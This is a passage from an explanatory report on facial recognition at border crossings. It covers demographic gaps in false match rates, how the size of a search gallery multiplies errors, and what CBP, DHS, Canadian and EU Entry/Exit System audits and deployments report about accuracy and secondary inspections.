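| Nigerian men, 20 to 35 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Polish women over 65 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 660 |
| Chinese women over 65 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 180 |

The Innovatrics algorithm falsely matches young Chinese men more than six times as often as young Polish men, while CloudWalk's falsely matches the Chinese men about one-thirteenth as often as the Polish men. Of the groups in the table, Nigerian women over 65 have the highest rate under both algorithms.

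Outside NIST's tests, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* tested a system on FairFace, a public collection of photographs, and found yet another ranking of groups by FMR. Indian faces had 2.5 times the FMR of the median group, Southeast Asian faces 2.1 times, Black faces the median rate and white faces 0.3 times. An agency therefore cannot assume that the groups most at risk of false matches in a published study will also be most at risk at its own gates.

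### Why some groups match more often

Greater resemblance between people in some populations cannot fully explain the differences in false match rates, because the ranking of populations depends on the algorithm. In the table above, the Polish rate is higher than the Chinese rate with one algorithm and lower with the other. Both algorithms ran on the same records, so wrong labels cannot be the main cause. An algorithm compares faces only on the features it measures, and developers' choices shape those features.

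Training data is the explanation that best fits the reversal. Developers train a network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to give higher scores to pairs that show the same person and lower scores to pairs that show different people. A network trained on few faces from one population has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. In announcing its 2019 study, NIST reported that some algorithms developed in Asia had no dramatic gap in false matches between Asian and Caucasian faces, while US-developed algorithms had high false match rates for Asian, African American and native groups. The Federation cites a 2011 study that similarly found Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces.

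This evidence is indirect, because companies rarely disclose what they train on, and NIST stressed that it had not studied causes. But according to the Federation, researchers who balanced open training sets still found unequal performance between men and women and between races, and some less balanced sets gave smaller gaps. Balance is also hard to define. One widely used set, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African images, but the Asian and Indian faces appear larger in their pictures. No one has settled whether "Asian" should count as one category, or where people of mixed descent belong.

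Training data from the developer's home region also cannot explain the gaps by age and sex. In every country in the table, and under both algorithms, women over 65 match falsely at least eight times as often as men aged 20 to 35. Older women may be scarce in every developer's data, and their faces may also have fewer features that the networks can use to tell them apart. The published rates are not enough to separate these explanations.

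Another cause, according to NIST's slides, is that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates across groups. Standard training rewards a network for telling people apart on average, so it can score well overall while still separating people in some groups poorly. Changes between versions suggest that developers have some control over this. The Federation studied the eight companies that had a system among the 20 most accurate in NIST's table and had submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's had grown, and the other companies had mixed results. The Federation simply correlated time with the size of each gap, which cannot show what the companies changed. Klare told the Federation that NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups.

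An agency that cannot change the algorithm can raise the threshold until the group with the highest false match rate (FMR) has an acceptable one, but this causes more false rejections. Better algorithms have reduced this drawback. According to the Federation, the best algorithm in January 2025 missed 0.13% of genuine pairs at NIST's target FMR of 0.00003, and in March 2026 the best one on mugshots missed about 0.2% at a much stricter FMR of 0.000001. A stricter threshold lowers every group's FMR but does not close the relative gap between groups. The lower rates matter most when a system compares each face with thousands of others.

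### Are the test photographs too clean?

Canmetin and colleagues, whom NIST quotes in its slides, object that the agency's test images are "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST accepts that it lacks pictures with every kind of defect, but replies that the critics assume high error rates require poor images. It says this is wrong for false matches, because the large differences between groups appear in well-controlled frontal portraits. Poor image quality may widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers have not yet fully described the effect.

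Evidence from outside NIST supports the reply. The forensic comparison study tested seven open systems. The highest group false match rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on ordinary photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 times the lowest at CCTV quality. On RFW, another public set of faces, the ratio was 6 to 19 on the original images and 9 to 20 at CCTV quality. Most of the gap in these tests was present in the better pictures, and degrading them widened it a little.

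The critics are more convincing about the error rate at a particular gate. NIST compares one portrait with another, while a gate compares a passport photograph with a live picture of someone who may be tired, turned aside or badly lit. Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as rejections. Grother showed that comparing faces of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for different people, and that turning the head sideways raises both the FNMR and the FMR. Few border cameras take pictures that small, but travellers often turn their heads.

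A clean test can show that an algorithm has unequal error rates across groups without predicting how many impostors a gate will admit. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure their own algorithm's accuracy on their own images. An agency can measure false matches without catching any real impostors by comparing stored photographs of different travellers of the same sex, age and birthplace.

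### Twins and close relatives

Relatives produce false matches in every demographic group. Grother lists twins and siblings among the reasons some pairs of different people score as high as two images of the same person. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for the face lock on its phones, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

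Twins are too rare to explain the gaps between groups. If 3% of a sample of 1,000 people are twins, and every twin's sibling is also in the sample, then 15 of the 499,500 possible pairs are twins, or about 1 in 33,000. Even if the algorithm matched all 15 pairs, twins could not produce a false match rate of 1 in 72.

The risk at a border comes from a family member borrowing a passport. The impostor may look much like the owner and share her surname and birthplace, and a threshold high enough to stop an identical twin would also reject many genuine travellers. Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases in which people may do better than software, if the pictures are good enough to show small differences such as a mole or a scar.

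## Searching many faces at once: how gallery size multiplies errors

A search compares one face with every face in the gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. A false match rate (FMR) that is tolerable at the Frankfurt kiosk, where the software makes one comparison, can make at least one false match almost certain if a visa office searches millions of records for Ama's face.

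### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose the person is not in the gallery. The search gives the right answer only if the algorithm rejects every stored face. It rejects any one of them with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, it rejects all N of them with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that at least one stranger gets through:

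FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

N × FMR is the average number of strangers a search returns. It overstates the FPIR in large galleries, where one search may return several strangers. The table assumes an FMR of one in a million.

| People in the gallery | N × FMR | Exact FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 0.042% | 0.042% |
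| 42,000 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% |
| 12 million | 1,200% (12 strangers per search) | over 99.99% |

When a gallery grows tenfold, about ten times as many searches return a false match, and operators typically respond by raising the threshold, as NIST explains. According to the formula, an algorithm that holds the FPIR at 0.0003, or one wrong result in 3,333 searches, needs an FMR of about 1 in 1.4 million for a gallery of 420 people, 1 in 140 million for 42,000 and 1 in 40 billion for 12 million.

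### Galleries that mix several groups

Because the FMR depends on who is compared with whom, a mixed gallery needs a separate term for each group in it. For a person from group i, and a gallery with n₁ people from group 1, n₂ from group 2 and so on:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

FPIRᵢ ≈ n₁ × FMRᵢ₁ + n₂ × FMRᵢ₂ + …

Here FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which the algorithm falsely matches someone from group i with someone from group 1.

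NIST works through a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the gallery. The algorithm falsely matches two women at a rate of 0.00001 and two men at 0.0000001, and it never matches a woman with a man. For a woman who is not in the gallery, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 (0.18 by the exact formula). For a man, it is about 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008. Although women make up only a fifth of the gallery, a search for a woman who is not in it is about 25 times as likely to return a false match as the same search for a man.

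The number of errors also depends on whom the agency searches for. If it searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it can expect about 200 wrong results for women and 8 for men. The overall rate would be 10.4%, but the rate would be about 20% for women and 0.8% for men. The agency could also cut the women's FPIR to 0.02 without changing the software by keeping only 2,000 women in the gallery. The people who choose which photographs go into a gallery therefore partly control its error rate.

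### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the software compares the new face with each stored face separately and then sorts the scores. Many algorithms work this way, but some developers add a step that normalises the scores, adjusting them based on the other results. In NIST's illustration, normalising raises the best candidate's score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.63 to 5.03. Each final score then depends on who else is in the gallery, so a one-to-one test of the same algorithm can't predict how often its searches will produce errors.

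Other algorithms skip most of the comparisons by arranging the templates in an index, such as a graph that links similar templates, and following the links towards the closest ones. This is faster, and the FPIR of some algorithms stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. But building the index takes work, deleting a person from it may not be simple, and the scores are harder to interpret. NIST advises testing such systems separately instead of inferring their errors from one-to-one results. A buyer can check a supplier's claim of a flat FPIR by running the same searches against a small gallery and a large one.

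### How CBP builds its galleries

CBP keeps its galleries small by including only the travellers it expects. Its Traveler Verification Service (TVS) starts from the passenger list that a carrier sends in advance, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule that extended US face checks to all foreign travellers. CBP gathers the photographs it can find of those passengers, which may come from earlier border inspections, US passports and visas, immigration applications or other dealings with the US government. TVS stores templates made from these photographs in a private cloud and searches them when a camera at the border or boarding gate takes a live picture.

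The gallery for a departing flight covers the people booked on it. The gallery for arrivals can be much larger because CBP uses the passenger lists for the flights and ships due that day. CBP also builds galleries for some buses, but bus and rail companies send their lists voluntarily.

Pedestrians and people in private cars come with no passenger list. For them, the Department of Homeland Security says, CBP may build a local gallery from photographs of foreigners who often cross at that port. CBP currently compares pedestrians one-to-one with their travel documents where possible, and is only running technical trials of galleries for people in cars. Unlike a flight gallery, a gallery of frequent crossers would leave out occasional visitors, any of whom could be falsely matched to someone in it. Many of the frequent crossers would probably also come from the same area across the border, which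 would increase the number of people in the gallery who resemble a given visitor.

The department says it limits the gallery for speed, since searching a few photographs takes less time than searching a whole government database. According to the formula, a smaller gallery also produces fewer false matches.

A small gallery can also leave out people who should be in it. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a NIST study of facial recognition for boarding flights (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), the government may hold no photograph of a first-time visitor, for example, or the airline's list may contain a mistake. These passengers get no match however good the algorithm is, so airline staff have to check their documents by hand.

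### One search on one flight

Suppose a Nigerian woman over 65 goes to the wrong gate, and ten of the passengers on the flight leaving from there are also Nigerian women over 65. In NIST's one-to-one test, the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched two such women about once in 72 comparisons. The chance that it would match her with at least one of the ten is 1 − (71/72)^10, or about 13%. For a Polish man aged 20 to 35 and ten passengers from the same group, the false match rate is 1 in 16,000 and the chance is about 0.06%.

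The example leaves out the other passengers, who add to the risk. In one-to-many tests, NIST found that false matches were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between people from different groups than between people from the same group, but there may be 400 of these other passengers on board.

Both figures also overstate the risk at a real gate, because NIST set its test threshold for an overall FMR of 0.00003 and real searches use stricter thresholds. A gate set for an FPIR of 0.0003 on a flight of 420 needs an average FMR about 1/42 of that. If every group's rate fell by the same factor, the woman's risk would drop to about 0.3% and the man's to about 0.0015%, so she would still be about 200 times as likely to match a stranger. But the gap may widen or narrow as the threshold rises, depending on the algorithm.

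### NIST's simulated flights

The 2021 study tested this kind of search on border photographs. Grother and colleagues built 567 galleries, each containing photographs of 420 people taken as they entered the United States. The people in each gallery had travel documents from the same region of the world. The researchers searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs taken at departure, mostly in 2018. In a further test, they put 42,000 people in each gallery to represent a security checkpoint for a whole airport. They set the thresholds so that only 0.03% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match.

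The table gives the share of travellers whom five of the algorithms failed to match, which is the false negative identification rate (FNIR).

| Algorithm | 420 people, all earlier photographs | 420 people, one photograph each | 42,000 people, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, February 2021 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| CloudWalk, February 2021 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Paravision, February 2021 | 0.07% | 0.41% | 0.72% |
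| NEC, October 2018 | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Neurotechnology, October 2019 | 1.02% | 2.02% | 31.93% |

Error rates in the larger galleries were often three times as high as in the smaller ones, a modest rise given that the larger galleries held a hundred times as many people. Some algorithms still missed fewer than 1% of travellers, but the Neurotechnology algorithm, which had looked acceptable on a single flight, missed almost a third. An airport that tries a system at one gate and then extends it to a central checkpoint should therefore test it again at the new size.

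Adding more photographs of each person helped more than anything else an agency could do without changing its software. With one photograph per person, the best algorithm identified every passenger on 428 of the 567 flights. With all the available entry photographs, an average of about six per person, it did so on 545.

Grother and colleagues calculate that an FPIR of 1 in 3,333 means one mismatch in about eight flights of 420 people. Most of these mismatches would do little harm, because nearly everyone at a gate is on the flight and a passenger's own photograph will usually score higher than a stranger's. The danger is that the rare person who is not booked will be matched to a passenger.

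The study is limited evidence of how working gates perform. The researchers had no record of the camera, place or time of each photograph, so they could not reconstruct actual flights, and they did not know how well their pictures represented those that CBP compares. The algorithms are now at least five years old.

Newer tests on much larger galleries show better results, at least for people who are in the gallery. In a NIST test with 12 million mugshots, an Idemia algorithm matched 99.88%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023). In June 2026, Grother told an audience that a recent leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the gallery if the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is unaltered and reasonably clear, with exceptions such as twins and deliberate attacks.

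### Measured gaps between groups

NIST's current one-to-many test of demographic differences uses a gallery of 349,746 adults photographed at US borders. They fall into eight groups: men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST searches the gallery with portraits from visa and other application offices, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that East European women have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.002.

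NIST reports that one algorithm's FPIR is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. The algorithm returns a false match in about 40% of searches on East Asian women who are not in the gallery. For another algorithm, no group's FPIR is more than three times that of East European women. An agency's choice between these two algorithms would affect East Asian women more than almost any change to its procedures could.

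Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. An East Asian woman can therefore be confused with 3.4 times as many people from her own group. Dividing each FPIR by the size of the group gives what NIST calls the implied FMR, which reduces the gap to about 60 times. The correction can also widen a gap. In one result NIST highlights, West African women have an FPIR 19 times that of East European women, although the gallery holds only 10,675 West African women. Per comparison, that gap is about 50 times. The FPIR gap would be wider in a gallery with more West Africans, such as one for a flight from Lagos. The calculation works only for algorithms that compare a face with every gallery entry.

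An agency may not know about such gaps, because it often uses the threshold that the developer recommends. Developers set that threshold using their own trials, whose participants may differ from the travellers at a particular border. NIST recommends independent tests before a system goes live, followed by large batches of searches run offline on the working system. The agency should then set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. This adds few misses if the groups' rates differ by a factor of three, but a factor of 200 requires a much higher threshold, at which an older algorithm may miss too many people to be useful.

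### Boarding gates, visa searches and watchlists

The harm from a given FPIR depends on how many of the people searched are absent from the gallery. At a boarding gate, almost everyone searched is in the gallery. If one person in 1,000 is not booked on the flight and the FPIR is 0.0003, the system wrongly accepts about one in every 3.3 million people at the gate.

When a visa office searches for duplicate applications, honest first-time applicants are not in the gallery, so any of them could be falsely matched to someone else. The gallery may hold millions of people, which makes a false match more likely.

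*Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) reports searches of a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs with an algorithm that Canon had submitted. At a threshold that gave men aged 30 to 45 a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 1,000, another group defined by age and sex had an FPIR of 1 in 35. If an office searched for 100,000 honest applicants from each group, its staff would have to clear about 100 people from the first and 2,900 from the second.

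When one person is on file under two names, a test may count a match between the two records as false, even though a visa office wants to find such matches. An examiner who dismisses every surprising match as a machine error would miss this kind of fraud.

Watchlist searches also run mostly on people who are not on the list. NIST gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is 1 in 2,000, so if 10,000 people visit each day, staff can expect five false alarms a day. If one real cheat also comes in each day and the system recognises them, five of the six alarms are still wrong. With a million people on the list and the same threshold, the system would flag 63% of innocent visitors. NIST notes that unequal false positive rates in watchlist searches harm bystanders.

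An agency can also search without a threshold and ask for, say, the eight most similar faces every time. Police investigators have traditionally worked this way. Every search for someone not in the gallery then returns eight wrong people, so the FPIR is 100%, and a human has to rule out each one. A detective with a single photograph can do this, but a visa office with thousands of applicants a day would need a very large staff.

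### Are rates below 1% too small to matter?

The security industry has argued that the gaps between groups look alarming only when expressed as ratios. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, points out that in NIST's 2019 results nearly all comparisons between countries gave an FMR below 1%, apart from those involving Somalia. On US mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any sex or racial group. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly argues that an algorithm can be highly accurate even if its error rates differ between groups.

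NIST answers that when an algorithm searches a gallery through a series of one-to-one comparisons, the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. The association's own example is an algorithm with an FMR of 0.025% for Black men. At that rate, a Black man using the passport of another Black man, chosen at random, would get through a passport gate one time in 4,000. If the algorithm searched for him in a gallery of 420 other Black men, the chance of a false match would be about 10%. In a gallery of 42,000, a false match would be practically certain.

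The industry has a reasonable case for the one-to-one check at Frankfurt. At a false match rate of 0.025%, the gate stops nearly all casual impostors, and even for a group with ten times that rate it stops 399 in 400. The case is weaker for searches, but the industry can fairly reply that no competent agency would search a gallery of 42,000 people at a threshold meant for comparing two. It would raise the threshold, and the VisionLabs and CloudWalk results show that in 2021 good algorithms could still find more than 99% of travellers at a higher one.

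However, an agency that picks the threshold from an overall average can still leave one group with a high FPIR, as the algorithm with the 200-fold gap shows. NIST's argument also does not apply to algorithms whose FPIR stays flat as the gallery grows. An agency would have to publish the FPIR of its worst-affected group, measured on its own gallery at the threshold it uses, to settle the question for a particular border.

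## What working border systems report, and what happens after a wrong result

CBP requires the face checks at its departure gates to match at least 97% of the travellers they cover (the true acceptance rate) and to falsely accept no more than 0.1%. According to the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's internal analysis found a true acceptance rate of at least 98% for every mode of travel and a false acceptance rate of 0.02%.

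An audit described in Biometric Update's *DHS audit urges upgrade of biometric vetting for noncitizens and asylum seekers* gives higher rates for March 2023, of 99.7% for arrivals by air and 98.8% for people entering on foot. The table applies these rates to an aircraft with 300 passengers.

| Rate | What it is | Passengers not matched |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | CBP's minimum | 9 |
| 98% | CBP's own estimate | 6 |
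| 99.7% | Arrivals by air, March 2023 | 1 |

An airport that handles 100 such flights a day would send 600 people to staff at the 98% rate and about 90 at the 99.7% rate.

The false acceptance figure is harder to convert into errors per flight. The department words the limit as a percentage of all travellers. On that reading, the limit would allow about one false acceptance every three flights, and CBP's estimate of 0.02% would mean one every 17 flights. But a false acceptance rate is normally a percentage of attempts by people who should not match. If each flight had one such person, the estimate would mean one false acceptance every 5,000 flights.

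### Whom the average leaves out

A match rate depends on which passengers the agency counts. DHS OIG (2018), the department's internal watchdog, reviewed a 2017 pilot at nine airports in which the technology matched 98% of passengers at the gate. Because of poor networks, too few dedicated staff and hurried boarding, CBP biometrically confirmed only 85% of all the passengers it processed, which would leave 45 people unconfirmed on a flight of 300. US citizens had the lowest confirmation rate, according to a passage quoted in *Inspector General Report* (2018) by EPIC, a Washington privacy group.

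The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found the same gap in a later audit. By May 2020 CBP had deployed the technology at 27 airports. Its departure checks met their accuracy goals but missed a separate goal of photographing 97% of travellers, according to HSToday, a US security news site. Airlines did not photograph everyone, and some cameras failed or had the wrong settings. Even if CBP had photographed 97% of travellers and matched 98% of those photographed, it would have confirmed only about 285 of 300 passengers.

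GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) also found that some privacy notices were outdated or missing and that CBP had audited only one of its 27 airline partners. GAO made five recommendations, including a plan for capturing the required photographs and an alert when performance falls below the set level. According to GAO, CBP had implemented two of them and completed five assessments of its air partners by July 2022. HSToday's *GAO Says CBP Needs to Expand Facial Recognition Program Awareness* reports that CBP planned to drop the 97% photography goal because airlines take part voluntarily and CBP cannot staff every gate. The Department of Homeland Security wrote in 2025 that CBP had addressed all five recommendations.

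As the department describes it, the 97% requirement for matching also leaves out children under 14 and people over 79, because it covers only travellers who were subject to biometric checks under older regulations. The 2025 rule ended the age exemption for photographs, so CBP may now photograph people whom the requirement does not cover. The department says that CBP's internal studies no longer justify the exemption, and that frequent new pictures will keep up with children's changing faces.

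An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the system matches 99% of 270 passengers and 90% of the other 30. The overall rate is 98.1%, which meets the requirement, but about three people fail in each group, even though the first group is nine times the size of the second.

CBP has looked for such gaps using chi-squared tests, which compare the number of matches in each group with the number expected if group membership made no difference. It reports no measurable effect of age, sex or nationality. CBP does not record race, so it uses citizenship, which is as rough a stand-in as the country of birth in NIST's data. A test on French or Brazilian citizens, for example, could miss a camera fault that affects only those with dark skin. The department described the method and the conclusion in its reply to critics of the rule, but did not give each group's match rate.

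### Does the 2019 NIST report support the 98%?

In one passage, the department attributes the rate of more than 98% to NIST's 2019 study of differences between groups. That study gives no single rate for the technology. The department itself quotes the study's finding that false negative rates ranged "from below 0.5% to above 10%", so some algorithms exceeded 98% and others fell well below that. NIST also tested the algorithms on stored photographs, without CBP's cameras, galleries or boarding staff.

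The version of the software also matters. In 2020 a CBP official told Congress that the agency was using an early version of an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. Homeland Security has used facial recognition on over 43.7 million people*. CBP planned to move to NEC-3 but had not yet installed it. NEC-3 had the second-lowest false negative identification rate in one part of NIST's testing.

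The department dismisses other studies because they did not evaluate CBP's specific algorithm, but neither did the 2019 report. NIST's 2021 simulation of boarding flights, in which an NEC algorithm from 2018 missed about 1% of passengers, gives the department better support. The department also points out that CBP's supplier ranks in the top five in most categories of NIST's latest one-to-many test. A match rate of 98% is therefore plausible, but the evidence that CBP achieves it comes from CBP's own analysis.

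Britain's Police National Database, which the Home Office runs, was using a Cognitec product released in 2020, although the company had since updated it several times. The National Physical Laboratory tested the installed version and found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

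Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions to NIST, the false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Police in New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and kept it for even longer without ever updating it. They used it for searches rather than at passport gates, but a border agency that never updates its software will also keep the error rates it had when bought.

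### The department's tests of its own systems

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security published a review of eight of its 14 uses of face recognition and face capture. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* lists the eight. Five belong to CBP: departures by air, arrivals by air, arrivals on foot, and the portals and phone app of Global Entry, a programme for pre-approved travellers. Two belong to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at airports, and one supports investigations of child sexual abuse.

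The review reported that the fully operational systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. The table shows the review's group results as given in news reports.

| System | Result by group |
|---|---|
| CBP systems, face matching | 98% for darker skin tones, over 99% for lighter |
| Global Entry portals | 97% for ages 18 to 30, over 99% for other ages |
| TSA identity check at security (CAT-2) | 98% for Black volunteers, over 99% for white volunteers |
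| TSA PreCheck prototype, finding the face | 88% to 97%, depending on the group |

MeriTalk reported the CBP and age results, as well as the comparison by race at TSA. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the CAT-2 test used more than 1,600 volunteers and took an average of 23 seconds per person.

The prototype was the exception to the good results. Its matching worked, but the software that checks whether a picture contains a face failed 12% of the time for the worst-served group and 3% for the best-served. Skin tone, race, sex and age all affected the failure rate. Face detection had also caused the unequal failures in the department's earlier kiosk tests. TSA added a manual way to take the photograph, which adds two or three seconds. The headline figure of 99% excludes this system because it was still a prototype.

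A small gap in success rates can mean a large gap in failure rates. A system that matches 98% of Black volunteers and more than 99% of white volunteers fails to match Black volunteers at least twice as often. Among 10,000 travellers from each group, about 200 Black and fewer than 100 white travellers would need a second check.

That gap may not be real. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*, the department designed its CBP tests to reliably detect only differences of five percentage points or more, so it could not tell whether smaller ones were genuine. By a standard sample-size calculation, a test needs about 210 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 99% and 94%. To detect a difference between 99% and 98% with the same chance, it needs about 2,300 in each group, more than the whole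 TSA test had. The review is therefore good evidence that these systems had no very large gaps, but weak evidence that they treated groups equally.

A 2023 department directive had required the tests. The department removed the directive from its website about three weeks after the change of president in January 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

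### Canada's redacted evaluation

The Canada Border Services Agency evaluated the face matching at its airport kiosks, and the broadcaster CBC obtained the report under access-to-information law. According to Biometric Update's *Canada border agency investigating possible bias of biometric airport kiosks*, the agency blacked out much of the report and declined to discuss it, citing national security. The evaluation team's emails discussed whether face recognition was less accurate for people with dark skin.

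Other agency research showed that officers inspected travellers from the Middle East, Africa and the Caribbean a second time far more often than those from the United States and Western Europe. Of the roughly 2 million second customs inspections the agency studied, officers had chosen to order only 140,000 (7%). The rest were automatic, mostly from the kiosks. Officers overruled about six in ten of the machines' referrals.

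These figures do not show that the face software was biased. A kiosk may also refer someone because of a faulty passport chip, a customs rule covering the country of departure, or an answer the traveller gave. A comment below the article makes this point and adds that border figures sometimes show the most failures among older men who are bald or white-haired. To separate the causes, the agency would have to count, by nationality, the referrals triggered only by a failed face match, and record how many of those travellers were genuine. Until an agency releases such a count, neither it nor its critics can use the referral rates to settle whether the software is biased.

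### Entry/Exit System results

The European Commission's main evidence for the EES is the number of people refused entry. Between its gradual start in October 2025 and the summer of 2026, the system screened about 110 million travellers, and border guards refused entry to 43,728 people, or about four in every 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*.

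Most of those refusals provide little evidence about face recognition. Guards turned away 16,383 people (37%) who could not justify their trip, which usually comes out in an interview or from their papers. They refused another 8,739 who would have overstayed, which the database can calculate from dates alone if the traveller uses one passport. According to earlier data, more than 400 people had been stopped with counterfeit documents. Guards also refused people before the EES existed, so only the increase in refusals can count as its effect.

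Biometrics are most useful when someone changes identity. In Romania, officials discovered that a traveller using two identities had already been refused entry several times. Wahl (2026), in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, judges that the case would probably have gone unnoticed without the EES. In the system's first six months, daily fingerprint checks against EU databases rose from about 17,000 to 87,000, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. These figures don't measure how often the checks are right.

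Delays have been the main problem. At Easter, waits at some airports reached two to three hours, and one flight from Milan to Manchester left with 34 of its 156 passengers. In July the EU refused to suspend the system but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). By 6 September the average wait was 13 minutes, but queues reached 41 minutes at Paris Charles de Gaulle and two and a half hours at Prague (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*).

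The parties blame different things:

- Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, says the system works well and attributes many delays to too few staff and poor airport infrastructure.
- The head of Fraport Greece, which runs 14 Greek airports, sees "fundamental flaws" in the border controls.
- Airlines want the power to suspend the checks whenever queues build up, and easyJet's chief executive called the queues unacceptable.
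- Gunnar Olson, a travel reporter, found that kiosks could take up to five minutes just to read a passport.

False rejections are unlikely to be the main cause of the queues. Suppose 200 passengers on one flight need an EES check and the airport has ten desks. At 25 seconds each, the queue clears in about 8 minutes. At 90 seconds, IATA's estimate under the EES, it clears in 30 minutes. If the face check fails for 2% of passengers, four people each need perhaps three more minutes with a guard, which adds little more than a minute to the queue. The length of the normal check matters far more, which supports both the airlines' complaint about the process and the Commission's call for more staff.

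Suspensions also leave gaps in the biometric data. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that border authorities have had to switch off the system when it was overwhelmed, so they collected no biometrics from passengers crossing at the time. A visitor who enters during a suspension may still have to enrol on the next trip, and until then the EES cannot link that person's face to a second passport. Nine countries, including Greece, had asked in a joint letter to keep the power to suspend checks beyond 6 September. Liang (2026) reports in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that the informal approval that followed has no end date. The travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" on 2 December, according to Cudahy (2026) in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*.

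None of these accounts gives a false rejection or false match rate for the EES, overall or by nationality, sex or age. In its review, the Commission asks member states to improve the quality of the biometrics they collect over the next year. Without error rates, it is impossible to tell whether poor pictures are delaying some groups of visitors more than others.

### What happens after a failed match

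If Ama's face check fails at Frankfurt, the guard can check her fingerprints instead. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security says an officer first examines the traveller's passport by hand, and may then ask questions or take fingerprints using the reader at every entry inspection booth.

Fingerprints are a strong second check. The department cites a 2004 NIST test in which the best system was 99.9% accurate with four or more fingers. If face and fingerprint failures were independent, a 2% face failure rate and a 0.1% fingerprint failure rate would leave one genuine traveller in 50,000 unidentified. But they may not be independent. The department notes that ageing dries the skin on the fingers and that manual work, such as bricklaying, causes matching problems. An older person with an old photograph could fail both checks for reasons related to age.

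If a match fails at departure, airline staff check the passport and boarding pass and can call CBP if they have doubts. Officers may also receive an immediate alert on a mobile device. If officers inspect the passenger and find nothing of concern, the passenger boards. The department states that face recognition alone never decides whether someone may enter, but acknowledges that mismatches have improperly delayed some travellers.

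Most travellers who fail the check turn out to be genuine, as expected when impostors are rare. Between May 2019 and September 2021, CBP officers sent about 23,000 people aged 14 and over to secondary inspection, a longer interview and search of records, because their faces did not match their travel documents, according to HSToday. CBP identified 39 impostors at airports over the same period, according to DHS OIG (2022). If all 39 were among those referred, about one in 590 people referred was found to be an impostor. Six of the 39 had criminal records, and prosecutors accepted three cases. The total number of impostors found had reached 1,767 by April 2023, a count that appears to include land crossings.

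CBP tightened the procedure during that audit, so officers can no longer override a mismatch for anyone aged 14 or over. The system instead sends the traveller to secondary inspection and alerts a supervisor. This stops a hurried officer from letting an impostor through, but a genuine traveller whose passport photograph is a poor likeness must also go through the longer inspection, even if the officer at the booth recognises them in it.

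Secondary inspection does not always resolve suspected fraud. Biometric Update's *Inspector General finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* reports that the inspector general examined 60 cases from 2022 to early 2024 in which officers suspected migrants of using fraudulent documents. In 47 of those cases, CBP eventually let the migrants into the country. The auditors chose the cases deliberately, so this share cannot be generalized to all suspected fraud.

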